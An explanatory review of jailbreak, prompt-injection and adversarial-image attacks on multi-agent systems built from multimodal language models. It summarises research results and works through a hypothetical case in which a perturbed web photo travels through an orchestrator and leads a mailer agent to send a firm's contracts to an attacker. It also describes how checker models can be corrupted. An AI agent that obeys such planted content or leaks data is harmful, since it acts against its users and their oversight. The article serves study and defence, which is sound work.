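# Jailbreak and adversarial attacks on multi-agent systems built from multimodal language models

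## What these systems are and where an attacker can reach them

A multimodal language model is a program that takes text and images, and in some versions sound or video, and answers in text. An agent is such a model running in a loop with standing instructions, a memory and tools, so it can also take actions such as opening a web page, saving a file or sending an email. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that exchange messages, files or memories while they work. Often one agent, the orchestrator, splits a task, assigns the parts and combines the results.

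Attacks on multi-agent systems grew out of two older lines of research. One is adversarial machine learning, which *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces to the early 2010s, when researchers began to study inputs that fool a trained model, such as slightly altered images that a classifier mislabels. The other is research on jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a language model produce what its safety training should make it refuse. *Agent Smith* (2024) combined the two in an attack on a group of agents and called the result an infectious jailbreak, in which each compromised agent passes the attack on with no further work by the attacker.

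The literature has since grown quickly. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on the security of multi-agent language-model systems. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 274 papers on agents in general and finds more work on text and code than on images, and more on single agents than on groups. Conclusions about multimodal agents therefore often have to be inferred from experiments with text-only agents.

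### Inside one agent

A model by itself takes one input and returns one output. The rest of the agent is ordinary software, called the scaffold, which runs the model in a loop. On each pass, the scaffold assembles a context, the single sequence of material that the model processes to produce its next output. The context contains the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the text history of messages and tool results, any images the agent has just received or captured, and items from long-term memory. That memory may hold far more past conversations and images than the context can fit, so a retrieval module selects which to include. It converts the current query and every stored item into lists of numbers and returns the items whose numbers are closest to the query's.

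The model then answers in text. If the text is a tool call, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the history and starts the next round. Shahriar and colleagues divide the loop into eight stages (perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation of the result, and reflection on it), though simple agents skip some of them. A wrong sentence can lead to a wrong action because the agent has tools. Xu and colleagues compare the agent to a deputy that acts with its user's privileges, so anybody who can steer the text can use those privileges too.

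An image goes through a few more steps than a sentence to enter the context. LLaVA-1.5, the open model in the *Agent Smith* experiments, handles images in a typical way. The software scales the picture to 336 by 336 pixels with three colour values each, or 338,688 numbers. A vision encoder, a separate neural network trained on captioned pictures, divides the image into 576 square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch shows and how it relates to its surroundings. A small connecting network converts those vectors to the length that the language model uses for words. The picture then takes up 576 word-like entries in the context, alongside those for the system prompt and the user's request, and the language model processes them all in the same way.

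Nothing in that sequence proves where an entry came from. The scaffold merges material from many sources into one stream, and a standard model has no built-in, verifiable way to separate a privileged instruction from content it should only process. Xu and colleagues call this problem instruction boundary collapse. Developers train models to rank system instructions above user messages, and user messages above tool results. But the ranking depends on the label on each passage, and the scaffold can attach the wrong label.

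### What an image offers an attacker

An attacker who wants to use text to make a model begin its answer with a particular sentence has to search for a prompt that works. A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands, with no intermediate values between tokens. The attacker therefore can't change a prompt by less than a whole token, and can only roughly predict the effect of each change.

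Pixels have hardly any such gaps. If he has the model's weights, he can compute for each of the 338,688 numbers whether raising it slightly makes his sentence more or less probable. That list of slopes is the gradient. He moves every value a little in the helpful direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats, and he clips the total change so that no value drifts far from the original. In symbols, with $x$ for the image, $\delta$ for the change, $q$ for the text that accompanies the image and $t$ for the sentence he wants, he looks for

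$$\max_{\delta}\ \log P(t \mid x+\delta,\ q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every pixel value } i.$$

One attack on web agents in the survey by Shahriar and colleagues limited $\epsilon$ to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, a change they describe as imperceptible. Image files store whole numbers, so the attacker must round the final pixel values, but rounding has little effect on that scale.

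The other attraction for attackers is a gap in safety training, though the evidence for it is less direct. Early open multimodal models had mostly textual safety training because developers built them by attaching a vision encoder to a finished language model. This fits well with Shahriar and colleagues' general explanation for failures of safety training, which is that models can handle kinds of input that the training missed, but refusal does not carry over to them. They also point to findings that refusal depends mainly on the first few words of an answer, so an attack that forces an agreeable opening tends to get the rest. An image can be optimised to force such an opening. Commercial developers have since added images to their safety training, and it is hard to judge from outside how much of the gap remains in the models of 2026.

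There is a more mundane advantage as well. Many defences scan messages for suspicious wording, and a perturbed photograph contains no wording to scan.

The agent loop weakens refusals even before anyone attacks it. Shahriar and colleagues describe an experiment that tested GPT-4o on the same malicious requests in several setups. On its own, the model refused every request. Clear refusals fell to 93.3 percent when the experimenters moved the user's goal into the system prompt. Letting the model act step by step lowered them to 73.3 percent, and feeding the results of each step back to it lowered them to 53.3 percent. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so the size of the drop may differ in its successors.

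### Jailbreak, prompt injection and perturbation

A jailbreak gets a model to break a safety rule. For example, a model may refuse to write a letter that would trick pensioners out of their savings, but write it when the user puts the same request into a picture of a half-finished form and asks the model to complete the form. Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*, describe the attacker's problem as a search for the input that makes a chosen output most probable. The attacker can vary only the wording when targeting a text model, but can vary wording, images and video together when targeting a multimodal model, which gives more places to hide a harmful request.

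Prompt injection hides instructions in content that an agent processes, and the agent follows them as if its user or operator had given them. The instructions need not break any safety rule. In an example from Mao and colleagues, a user tells a shopping agent to add 20 apples to the cart, and an attacker causes it to add 10 bananas. This is prompt injection if the attacker hid the instruction on the shop's page. Adding bananas isn't forbidden, but the attacker had no authority to order it. Mao and colleagues classify the case as an agent jailbreak. Many researchers use "jailbreak" this way, but it blurs the difference between getting a model to do something forbidden and getting it to obey the wrong person.

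An adversarial perturbation is a small computed change to an image that makes a model give an output the attacker chose. By itself, it may cause only a wrong answer. For example, a model might record a photographed receipt for 40 dollars as 400 because of changes to the image that a bookkeeper would not see. *Navigating the Risks* (Gan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines the underlying concept, an adversarial example, as an input $x+\delta$ that stays as close as possible in meaning to the original but that the model $g$ gets wrong. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, so $g(x+\delta) \neq o$, where $o$ is the original label, while a targeted attack must produce the attacker's chosen answer $t$, so $g(x+\delta) = t$.

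"Perturbation" describes how an attacker makes an input, while "jailbreak" and "injection" describe what the input achieves, and a single image can be all three. For example, the infectious image in *Agent Smith* was a perturbation that carried a jailbreak.

Which of these terms applies to an attack affects which defences can stop it. Xu and colleagues attribute both jailbreaks and injections to the mixing of instructions and data in one stream, but they attribute adversarial examples to an agent's failure to check that what it observes is authentic. The altered receipt contains no instruction, so even a perfect detector of hidden instructions will miss it. Success rates also need to be read with the type of attack in mind, since a 40 percent rate of wrong totals is much less serious than a 40 percent rate of scam letters.

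### Position, knowledge, aim and reach

An attacker's position largely determines what he can reach. Yang and colleagues distinguish between an outsider who controls content or services that the system uses, a user who comes in through the normal interface, a member who controls one or more of the agents, and someone who controls shared infrastructure. Attacks on infrastructure differ depending on which part the attacker controls. An attacker in the message channel can rewrite what one agent sends to another without compromising either agent. An attacker in a shared tool or memory has to wait for agents to use it, but what he plants there can outlast the conversation in which he planted it.

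Ordinary conversational input is the most studied way to attack an agent. It accounted for 56.8 percent of the 74 papers on threats to agents for which Shahriar and colleagues could identify an entry point. Tool responses appeared in 24 papers, the observed environment (screenshots, page structure, files) in 20, retrieved documents in 17, and messages between agents in five. Shahriar and colleagues attribute the focus on conversational input partly to convenience, because typing a prompt requires no infrastructure. The counts are weak evidence of where real attackers will go.

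Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. With white-box access, he has the model's weights and can run the gradient method. With black-box access, he can only send inputs and look at outputs. An attacker with partial knowledge may know the system prompt or the list of tools. Of the 77 papers in the same survey that stated an assumption, 51.9 percent gave the attacker black-box access, 27.3 percent gave him no access to the model, 15.6 percent gave him the weights, and 5.2 percent gave him partial knowledge. The white-box share is presumably higher among attacks on pixels, since the most efficient method needs the weights. An attacker who lacks them can optimise his image on an open model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the closed model he is targeting. Much of the disagreement over how dangerous image attacks are is about how often they transfer.

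An attacker may want to produce harmful output, trigger a harmful action, steal data, cause wrong answers or stop the system from working. Among the 79 papers that named an attacker's objectives, Shahriar and colleagues found unauthorized actions in 65.8 percent and data theft in 46.8 percent. Content policy violations, the usual goal of a chatbot jailbreak, came third at 38.0 percent, followed by deception or misinformation at 27.8 percent and denial of service at 17.7 percent. A paper could count more than once.

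The number of agents an attacker must reach depends on his aim. He needs only one to email a company's files to a stranger, if that agent has the email tool. Reaching the orchestrator may be enough to stop all work. He needs several agents to swing a vote. The classical theory of fault-tolerant agreement guarantees a sound result only while fewer than a third of the members are faulty. Yang and colleagues give the example of a group of seven in which three malicious agents exceed this limit.

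The number of agents that agree can be misleading, though. If all six agents run on the same model, an image that corrupts one will quite likely corrupt any other that processes it, and their agreement should then count as no more than one vote. Yang and colleagues make the same point about agents that share a prompt or a source of evidence, even when there is no deliberate collusion.

### Openness and communication as separate causes

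A group of agents is open to the extent that it admits unvetted content, agents or tools, and communicative to the extent that its members pass messages to one another. Yang and colleagues treat admission and message transfer as separate interfaces, and a toy calculation shows why that is sensible.

Suppose six agents read outside material but never communicate, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of reading a malicious item that corrupts it. The chance that at least one agent is corrupted is $1 - 0.95^6$, or about 26 percent, and the average number corrupted is 0.3. If the agents do communicate and, in the worst case, one corrupted agent always corrupts the other five, the chance that an attack gets in is still 26 percent, but the average number corrupted rises to about 1.6. In this model, communication doesn't make it easier for an attack to get in, but each attack that does corrupts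 roughly five times as many agents. Closing the group to outside content lowers the 5 percent chance towards zero however much the agents communicate, which leaves users and insiders as the remaining sources of attack. Real groups fall short of the worst case, and experiments on spreading attacks try to measure by how much.

These systems are open to attackers through the outside content they read and, less obviously, through their tools. An agent chooses among tools by processing their written descriptions, so whoever writes a description gets text into the agent's context before the tool is used. The protocols that let agents find tools and each other across company boundaries add more such text. Systems with open membership, such as social networks whose users are themselves agents, are even more open. An attacker can keep adding malicious members to them, so the malicious share is not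 fixed. Yang and colleagues conclude that a guarantee of safety up to a given fraction of malicious members is incomplete until the system has rules about who counts as a member.

Communication between agents can also raise the priority of a request. An orchestrator paraphrases the request as a goal and writes it into the system prompt of the agent that will do the work. Shahriar and colleagues observe that text that arrived with low priority then reaches the next model with the highest priority. The paraphrase can also soften a harmful request into operational language before any model has judged it. They describe an experiment on a web agent in which switching off the paraphrasing step brought back clear refusals in 13.3 percent of cases. That experiment involved a single agent with one rewriting step, whereas a chain of agents has several.

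### Six agents, one of which reads the web

A small firm's purchasing desk might use six agents: an orchestrator, a web reader, an analyst, a bookkeeper, a reviewer and a mailer. Only the web reader can open web pages, and only the mailer can send anything outside the system. If every agent can message every other, each has five possible recipients, so there are 30 directed links. In a star, where the five specialists exchange messages only with the orchestrator, there are 10 links, five in and five out. For $n$ agents the two counts are $n(n-1)$ and $2(n-1)$, so 20 agents would have 380 links when fully connected and 38 in a star.

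An attacker wants the firm's supplier contracts. He publishes a product page with a perturbed photograph on it.

1. The web reader captures the page while comparing prices. The photograph enters its context, and its report now includes a sentence that the attacker optimised the pixels to produce, to the effect that the supplier needs copies of the current contracts at a certain address.
2. The report goes to the orchestrator as a normal internal message.
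3. The orchestrator turns the request into an assignment and writes it into the mailer's instructions.
4. The mailer, which has never processed a web page, attaches the contracts and sends them.

Yang and colleagues find that no single step looks wrong in published tests of control-flow hijacking, in which outside content travels through trusted agents to a coding or email agent with special privileges. The system allows the input, the intermediate task is plausible, and the last action is valid as a request from its immediate sender, so the violation can be seen only by following the whole path.

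In this version, the pixels reached only the web reader, and the attack travelled as text from the second step on. The web reader could also pass on the photograph itself. If it forwards the file, the perturbation arrives intact and can work directly on the next agent, provided that agent's model is similar enough. If it saves the file to a shared memory, a retrieval module may deliver it to the bookkeeper a week later without any message passing between the two agents. A rule that only text may leave the web reader would block both of these routes but none of the four steps listed.

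Cutting the links from 30 to 10 helps less than the drop suggests. In the fully connected group, 65 routes run from the web reader to the mailer without visiting any agent twice, and blocking the direct link leaves 64 of them. In the star, the only route runs through the orchestrator, so a defender can put the strongest check there, but an attacker who gets past it can reach every other agent in one more message.

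Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured something close to this with text. In their system, an orchestrator and five specialist agents analysed financial filings, and one specialist took in outside documents. Documents with hidden instructions made that agent act outside its role in 48 percent of attempts. Poisoned output from a compromised agent made the receiving agent act outside its role in 36 percent. If the two steps were independent, about 17 percent of planted documents would also compromise a second agent.

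That product is best read as a rough upper estimate for the three 2024 models tested, because the researchers reported the highest of the three models' rates for each attack and revised failed payloads until more of them worked. They also didn't test a single agent for comparison, so although the results show that injected text can pass from agent to agent, they don't measure how much of the risk comes from using six agents.

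### When other agents help

Adding an agent also adds a chance to catch mistakes. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (2026) notes that later agents may revise one agent's error, but may also accept it, amplify it or pass it along. Yang and colleagues likewise hold that interaction between agents can lower risk as well as raise it.

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best controlled evidence on how the arrangement of agents affects safety. The study gave harmful tasks to single agents and to groups running on the same model. In a browser, a single GPT-4o agent completed 10 of 100 harmful tasks. A star, in which an orchestrator directs four specialists, completed 31. A mesh, in which the specialists message one another directly with no orchestrator, completed 7, and an orchestrator with a single executor completed 5. The mesh was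 safer than the star despite having more links between agents. Hagag and colleagues suggest this is because a specialist in the star receives only an isolated instruction, such as to click a button or fill in a field, while every agent in the mesh sees the whole goal and can refuse it.

The protective effect is fragile. The difference between 7 and 10 is only three tasks and could easily be chance, though the jump to 31 could not. The mesh also completed fewer harmless tasks than the lone agent, 81.0 percent against 92.9 percent. Every group completed more harmful programming tasks than the single agent: GPT-4o alone completed 9.4 percent, the four-specialist star 17.5 percent, the mesh 20.6 percent and a chain 42.5 percent. In a chain, each agent works from the previous agent's output, and a harmful request resembles an ordinary specification after passing through a design stage.

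The choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the layout, and some of the high figures reported in this field are specific to GPT-4o. The newer GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 percent of the harmful browser tasks, however Hagag and colleagues divided the roles, and none of the harmful programming tasks.

In all of those tests, a malicious user typed a bad request, so an agent only had to recognise the request as bad to refuse it. The reviewer in the purchasing firm has a harder job because it receives a reasonable request from a colleague and can catch the fraud only if it knows where the request came from, which a summary will not include. If the reviewer checks the original page and runs on the same model as the web reader, the photograph may well work on it too. A reviewer on a different model has a better chance of catching the fraud, as long as the image does not transfer to that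 model.

Experimenters can test directly whether a group of agents made an attack worse, but few do. *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) criticizes most existing work on multimodal and multi-agent attacks for merely corrupting one agent or a shared tool while the other agents pass the error along. Yang and colleagues propose removing the connection between agents and running the attack again. If the harm stays the same, the weakness belongs to the single agent. If it shrinks, communication was amplifying it, and if it disappears, the harm arose only from the combination. The same test would also show whether the other agents had been limiting the harm, since it would grow once they could no longer step in.

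## Images planted on web pages and screens

The attack on the purchasing desk began when an agent captured a web page. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) measured how often that step works. They wrote 200 adversarial tasks for the classified-ads, shopping and forum sites in VisualWebArena, a set of working websites for testing web agents.

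The attacker in these tasks is an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller or the author of a forum post. They can't change the agent's instructions, other people's listings or the design of the site. They can either add one piece of text to their own listing or alter one image in it, changing each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 256. The image takes up less than 5 percent of the page.

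The attacker may want to mislead the agent into reporting the wrong colour, price or seller's email address, or to make it take an action, such as putting his product in the cart or leaving a review. A script checks the agent's answer and the final state of the site to see whether the attack succeeded. Wu and colleagues kept only tasks that a good agent completed without an attack, and they started every run on the page with the planted content. Their success rates therefore apply only when the agent has already found the attacker's listing, which it often won't on a real site.

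### An agent as a graph of parts

A web agent may contain several models. The policy model chooses the next action. A captioner, often a small open model running on the user's side, may first describe each image in words for the policy model. An evaluator may review the finished attempt and, if it judges the attempt a failure, write a comment for a second try.

Wu and colleagues draw these parts as nodes in a graph, with an arrow wherever one part's output becomes another's input. They give each arrow $e$ a weight for how much of the attack gets through it:

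$$\lambda(e) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_e}\left[\mathrm{AdvIn}(c)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the output passed along the arrow in one run, and $p_e$ is the distribution of such outputs after the attack has acted on everything upstream. $\mathrm{AdvIn}(c)$ is the highest success rate that $c$ could lead to if the attacker did nothing further. For a caption, it is 1 if a policy model that followed the caption perfectly would carry out the attacker's goal, and 0 otherwise.

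Suppose 80 percent of captions promote the attacker's goal and the policy model follows half of those. The arrow out of the captioner then has weight 0.8 and the arrow out of the policy model has weight 0.4, because the policy model blocks half of the adversarial captions it receives. Each weight depends only on the parts upstream of its arrow, so a developer who replaces a later part doesn't have to measure the earlier ones again. The nodes could also be whole agents instead of parts of one.

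When GPT-4o was the policy model, the most effective attack was a plain-text instruction written into the listing. It achieved the attacker's goal in 40 percent of tasks, even though every task required the agent to look at the screenshot.

An attacker limited to images did nearly as well if the agent used an open captioner. The attacker ran the gradient method on the captioner until it produced the chosen text, which it did for 92 percent of the images. An agent running on GPT-4o then carried out the attacker's goal in 31 percent of tasks, compared with 67 percent for the older GPT-4V. Wu and colleagues guess that the difference comes from training GPT-4o to rank instructions by their source.

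If every part of the agent is closed, the attacker has to design the image using a substitute model. Wu and colleagues used CLIP, a family of open models that convert images and text into lists of numbers, with similar lists for a picture and its description. They altered a product photo until four CLIP encoders placed it near a false description and away from an unwanted one, then showed it to GPT-4o. When GPT-4o captioned each image separately before acting, 38 percent of its captions contained the false content and the attack succeeded in 19 percent of tasks. When it received only the full screenshot, the attack succeeded in 10 percent.

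The size of the image and the text around it account for some of that drop. In a simplified test, an image 128 pixels across on a 2,048-pixel screen, next to text that described it correctly, fooled the model 13 percent of the time. An image 256 pixels across on a 512-pixel screen with no such text, a setup more like a phone app, fooled it 55 percent of the time.

### Adding a checker

Wu and colleagues tested two designs that should make an agent safer by having a second model check the first. In one, an evaluator reviews the whole attempt and can trigger one retry. In the other, the policy model proposes several actions, and a value function (a model that scores how promising each action is) determines which one the agent takes. They compared checkers given a clean caption of the attacker's image with checkers given a corrupted caption.

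| Agent | Only the policy model attacked | Policy model and checker attacked | Only the checker attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 31% | n/a | n/a |
| Evaluator with one retry | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| Value function | 26% | 38% | 8% |

A clean evaluator caught fewer than half of the bad attempts. Of the original 31 points, 18 got past it, and the retries added another 7. A corrupted evaluator approved slightly more bad attempts and also rejected some good ones, with comments that steered the retry towards the attacker's goal.

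The increases from 31 percent to 36 and 38 percent are small, amounting to 10 and 14 of the 200 tasks. Chance could produce them, though that is somewhat less likely because both designs showed an increase. The 8 percent figures are more informative because in those runs the policy model had received nothing from the attacker, so the checker alone introduced the attack.

The purchasing desk's reviewer would face the same risk if it checked the original page. Even the clean checkers removed only five or six points, so isolating a checker is not enough if its judgement is poor.

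Telling GPT-4o to trust the screenshot over the captions and to ignore suspicious instructions did not help, and paraphrasing the untrusted text only lowered the attack success rate from 31 to 27.5 percent. Having GPT-4o caption every image itself and overrule any caption that disagreed cut the captioner attack's success to almost nothing. But the CLIP attack had corrupted 38 percent of GPT-4o's own captions, so an attacker who knew about this defence could switch to that attack. The defence also requires captioning many images, since 70 percent of the pages in the tests had more than ten.

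### Patches on a computer screen

An agent that operates a whole computer has more software between the screen and the model. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked such agents in Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft test environment. At each step the agent takes a screenshot. A program called a screen parser finds the buttons, icons and text, draws numbered boxes around them and lists what each box contains. The model receives the list and the marked-up screenshot, shrunk to fit its input, and answers with code that the agent runs.

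The "MIP" in the title stands for malicious image patch, an altered region of the screen such as the middle of a desktop background or the picture in a social media post. In these tests it covered about a seventh of the screenshot. The attacker can't compute a gradient through the parser, and if the altered pixels made the parser draw a new box, the box would cover part of the patch. Aichberger and colleagues worked around these problems in four steps.

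1. They ran the parser on the clean screenshot and kept its boxes and its list fixed.
2. They chose a region that no box overlapped. Where the layout fixed the region, as in a social media post, they could change the picture until no box appeared on it.
3. They optimised the pixels in that region on the marked-up screenshot, with a smooth approximation in place of the shrinking step, and rounded the values to whole numbers as they went.
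4. Every so often they ran the parser again. If it had drawn a box inside the patch, they would return to the last good version and continue in another direction.

They never needed to go back, apparently because the changes were too small to affect the parser.

Aichberger and colleagues' patches make the model write out the attacker's entire program, whereas Wu's captioner attack only steered the agent towards a goal and left it to work out the actions. They tried a 33-token program that fills up the computer's memory and a 52-token one that opens a pornographic website. They optimised the patches until the model gave every token a probability above 99 percent, and counted a success only if the output matched exactly.

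An image patch optimised for one request and one screenshot always worked on that pair. It worked 31 to 100 percent of the time with other requests, but never with other screenshots. New patches were therefore optimised over 12 requests and 12 screenshots together, which took 20,000 to 28,000 steps, compared with at most 3,000 for the single-pair patches. On requests and screenshots not used in the optimisation, the new patches worked every time when the model always picked its most probable next token, and 75 to 90 percent of the time when it sampled from its full range of probabilities.

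Success rates fell under harder conditions. With an unfamiliar parser and the most probable tokens, they ranged from 40 to 98 percent. In another test, the agent started at an empty desktop and had to open a browser and find the social media site before it reached the patch. There, the memory program ran on 67 percent of new screenshots and the website program on 42 percent.

The test conditions favored the attacker. No icon covered the patch on the desktop, and the attacker's post always came first in the feed. In the browser test, the researchers also pasted the patch into screenshots after the agent had reached the site, so the patch did not go through any compression a real platform applies to uploads.

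Aichberger and colleagues warn that patches could spread on their own, like a computer worm. If the program made an agent like or share the post, other people's agents would capture it too. This spread is untested, since neither of the programs in their experiments shares anything, but the argument is reasonable because pressing a share button is no harder than opening a website. But each new victim would have to be logged in and running a model that the patch was built for. A patch could spread more easily among agents that send images directly to one another.

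They suggest a verifier that receives only the user's request and the proposed action, never the screenshot, so the patch could not affect it directly. The verifier would easily detect that a request to summarise some posts had turned into a program that fills the memory. It would have more trouble with an action that might have been part of the task, such as opening one more link.

### Whether the attacker needs the weights

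All the patches targeted Llama 3.2 Vision, a family of open models from Meta. Aichberger and colleagues optimised one patch against three versions at once, and it worked on each at least 92 percent of the time. It failed on a fourth version, which they had left out of the optimisation.

Such failures to transfer are the main objection to image attacks as a practical threat, since many agents run on closed models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence for this objection. The researchers worked with more than 40 open models. Most came from Prismatic, a research suite that combines different vision encoders with language models such as Llama 2 and Vicuna. They also built new models on Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral.

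Researchers optimised images against 30 multimodal language models individually and then against three groups of eight. Every image jailbroke every model it was optimised against, and optimising against eight models took about as many steps as optimising against one. The images had almost no effect on other models, even those that shared a vision encoder or language model with an attacked model.

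Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for conditions under which transfer does happen. They took four models with identical starting weights and partly shared training data, and optimised an image on one of them. The image raised the other three models' scores for harmful and useful answers from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 87.5 percent on the model attacked. They also tried an image on later versions of the same model. On a version trained for three passes through the data instead of one, the score fell to about 40 percent, compared with about 30 percent with no attack. They got close to full success only when they attacked eight near-copies of a target together, and even that failed against a model trained in two stages instead of one. They say that transferable image jailbreaks may still exist.

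In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built jailbreak images on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and tested them on two closed models. They report that GPT-5.6 gave a prohibited answer to 41.94 percent of harmful questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 47.05 percent.

Their method begins with two images, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that already jailbreak the open model. It then looks for a curve between them on which every image works:

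$$\phi(u) = (1-u)^2 x_1 + 2u(1-u)\,x_c + u^2 x_2, \qquad 0 \le u \le 1$$

The attacker adjusts $x_c$, which bends the curve, until images along its whole length work. In one test on Qwen3-VL-8B, all 21 images sampled from the curve succeeded, compared with 12 of 21 from a straight line. The curve therefore provides many working images, some of which may work better on the target model than others.

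To find those, Zhang and colleagues train two small classifiers for each target. One predicts whether the target will answer or refuse, and the other predicts whether its answer will be harmful. Both learn from the target's own responses to earlier jailbreak images.

Schaeffer's attacker had no contact with the target, while Zhang's doesn't know the target's weights but has studied its answers. This difference accounts for part of the disagreement between their results. On InternVL3.5-8B, an open model that Zhang and colleagues treated as a target, removing the classifier that predicts refusals cut the success rate from 70 to 39 percent. That is still much higher than Schaeffer and colleagues' results would suggest. Zhang's models are newer and the optimisation is different, and it isn't clear which of these matters.

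Zhang and colleagues compare their images with one older attack on closed models, but not with the same questions next to an unaltered photograph, so the contribution of the altered pixels is unknown. Their averages also give equal weight to 13 categories, some much milder than others. GPT-5.6 gave prohibited answers to 59.83 percent of the questions on financial advice and 20.56 percent of those on illegal activity. The researchers also asked a chat model single questions and supplied the image directly, whereas a web agent would see the image as a small part of a screenshot.

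Whether an image works on a model it wasn't built for probably also depends on the output the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues' CLIP images sometimes worked on GPT-4o without using any feedback from its responses, but they only had to give a false impression of a product. Aichberger and colleagues needed an exact program, token for token, and couldn't get it even from a close relative of the models they had attacked. Different models may well recognize roughly the same things in a picture but produce different text in response.

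An agent built on a closed model may still have open components, such as a captioner. The captioner attack affected GPT-4o without transferring to it, because GPT-4o received the corrupted captions as ordinary text.

### Words in plain sight

An attacker can also put readable words on a web page. If an agent works from screenshots, it receives those words as pixels, so text injection and image injection become the same thing. Aichberger and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which fake pop-up windows distracted agents from their tasks and got them to click.

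Visible text in images can also bypass some refusals. FigStep, the older attack in Zhang's comparison, writes the harmful request in an image. It obtained prohibited answers from GPT-5.6 in 17.25 percent of cases and from Gemini 3.1 Pro in 19.71 percent. These are jailbreaks by a user, so the rates don't measure how often an agent would obey a sign in a stranger's photograph. They suggest that safety training still doesn't fully cover text in images.

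People can also read the words, and a filter can extract them from the image, which is a disadvantage for the attacker. Wu and colleagues point out that a seller can more plausibly deny having tampered with a photo if it contains faint noise instead of text.

### Injection rates in 2026

Results for GPT-4o agents are now out of date. Kumar and colleagues, for example, found that a browser agent built on GPT-4o complied with harmful requests far more often than the same model did in a chat. More recent figures come mainly from system cards, the test reports that developers publish when they release a model.

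Injection success rates depend heavily on what the agent is operating and how many tries the attacker gets. According to figures VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 injection attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 percent.

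If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 86 percent of the time ($1 - 0.822^{10} \approx 0.86$). The real rate was below 86 percent even after 200 attempts, so some scenarios must be much more resistant than others. A single-attempt rate therefore can't be scaled up to predict how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

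Newer models do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0 percent of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists resistance to injection in coding, computer use and browser use among Opus 5's largest safety gains. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero successes would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3 percent, and attackers can also devise scenarios that the testers didn't.

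OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5 percent for Astra within 15 attempts per scenario, against 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions and combined coding, computer use and other tools, so it provides no separate rate for browsers or screens. The attacks and safeguards may have differed from those behind Opus 5's 2.0 percent, so comparing each model's improvement over its predecessor is safer than ranking the two models directly. OpenAI also reports that Astra resisted 99.79 percent of indirect injections in internal tests that use an automated attacker called GPT-Red. That figure is an average over individual attacks, so it will be higher than the chance of resisting 15 in a row.

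OpenAI tested whether Astra responds safely to disallowed requests that combine text and pictures, which measures resistance to jailbreaks by a user rather than to planted images. OpenAI describes the Gray Swan attacks as instructions embedded in untrusted content and gives no separate result for perturbed images. Like the altered receipt, the photographs in Wu's CLIP attack contain no instruction, so Astra's training against malicious instructions may not help much with them.

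## Images that spread from agent to agent

The planted images described so far each corrupted one agent. Aichberger and colleagues suggested that a patch could cause an agent to share it, spreading it to other people's agents, but they didn't test this. Two studies from 2024 tested whether a perturbed image can pass between agents. *The Wolf Within*, by Tan, Zhao and colleagues, followed an image from one agent to another, while *Agent Smith* released one into a population of agents.

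### A single hop

Tan and colleagues call their two agents the wolf and the sheep. The wolf receives a perturbed image with a harmless request, such as "describe this image", and writes a text. The sheep then receives that text and the same image. The attacker wants the sheep to write a specific harmful answer chosen beforehand.

His objective is to find a change to the image, within a fixed limit on its size, that brings the sheep's answer as close as possible to the chosen one. He doesn't decide what the wolf should write. Any text will do if it helps, so the optimisation runs through both models:

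1. The wolf processes the image and the harmless request, and writes its text.
2. The sheep processes that text and the image. The attacker measures how improbable his chosen answer is as the sheep's output.
3. He computes the gradient of that measure back through the sheep, through the wolf's text and through the wolf, until he has a slope for every pixel.
4. He adjusts the pixels accordingly and starts again.

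The wolf's text complicates step 3 because it consists of whole tokens, and choosing between tokens is not differentiable. To compute the gradient, Tan and colleagues used the Gumbel trick, a standard workaround that replaces each choice with a smooth approximation.

The researchers tested LLaVA with images and PandaGPT, an open model that also accepts sound, with perturbed audio. The target answers covered 14 kinds of content that OpenAI prohibits, and the researchers judged by hand whether each attempt had worked. Success rates across these categories ranged from 82 to 100 percent for LLaVA, with an average of 93 percent, and from 0 to 76 percent for PandaGPT, with an average of 31 percent. Because the two tests used different models as well as different media, the gap doesn't show that audio attacks are less effective than image attacks.

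The samples were so small that a single answer changes a category's percentage by about six points. The results table lists 18 trials per category, but every percentage in it is a multiple of one seventeenth, so either the count is a misprint or one trial is missing.

A larger problem is that the sheep received the perturbed image too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every image they optimised against a model jailbroke that model without a second agent. Tan and colleagues don't report a run in which the sheep gets the image with an ordinary question, so the wolf's text may have contributed very little. The experiment might show one agent corrupting another, or one image corrupting two agents in turn. The wolf's text was also gibberish to a human reader, so it would be easy to notice in a message log.

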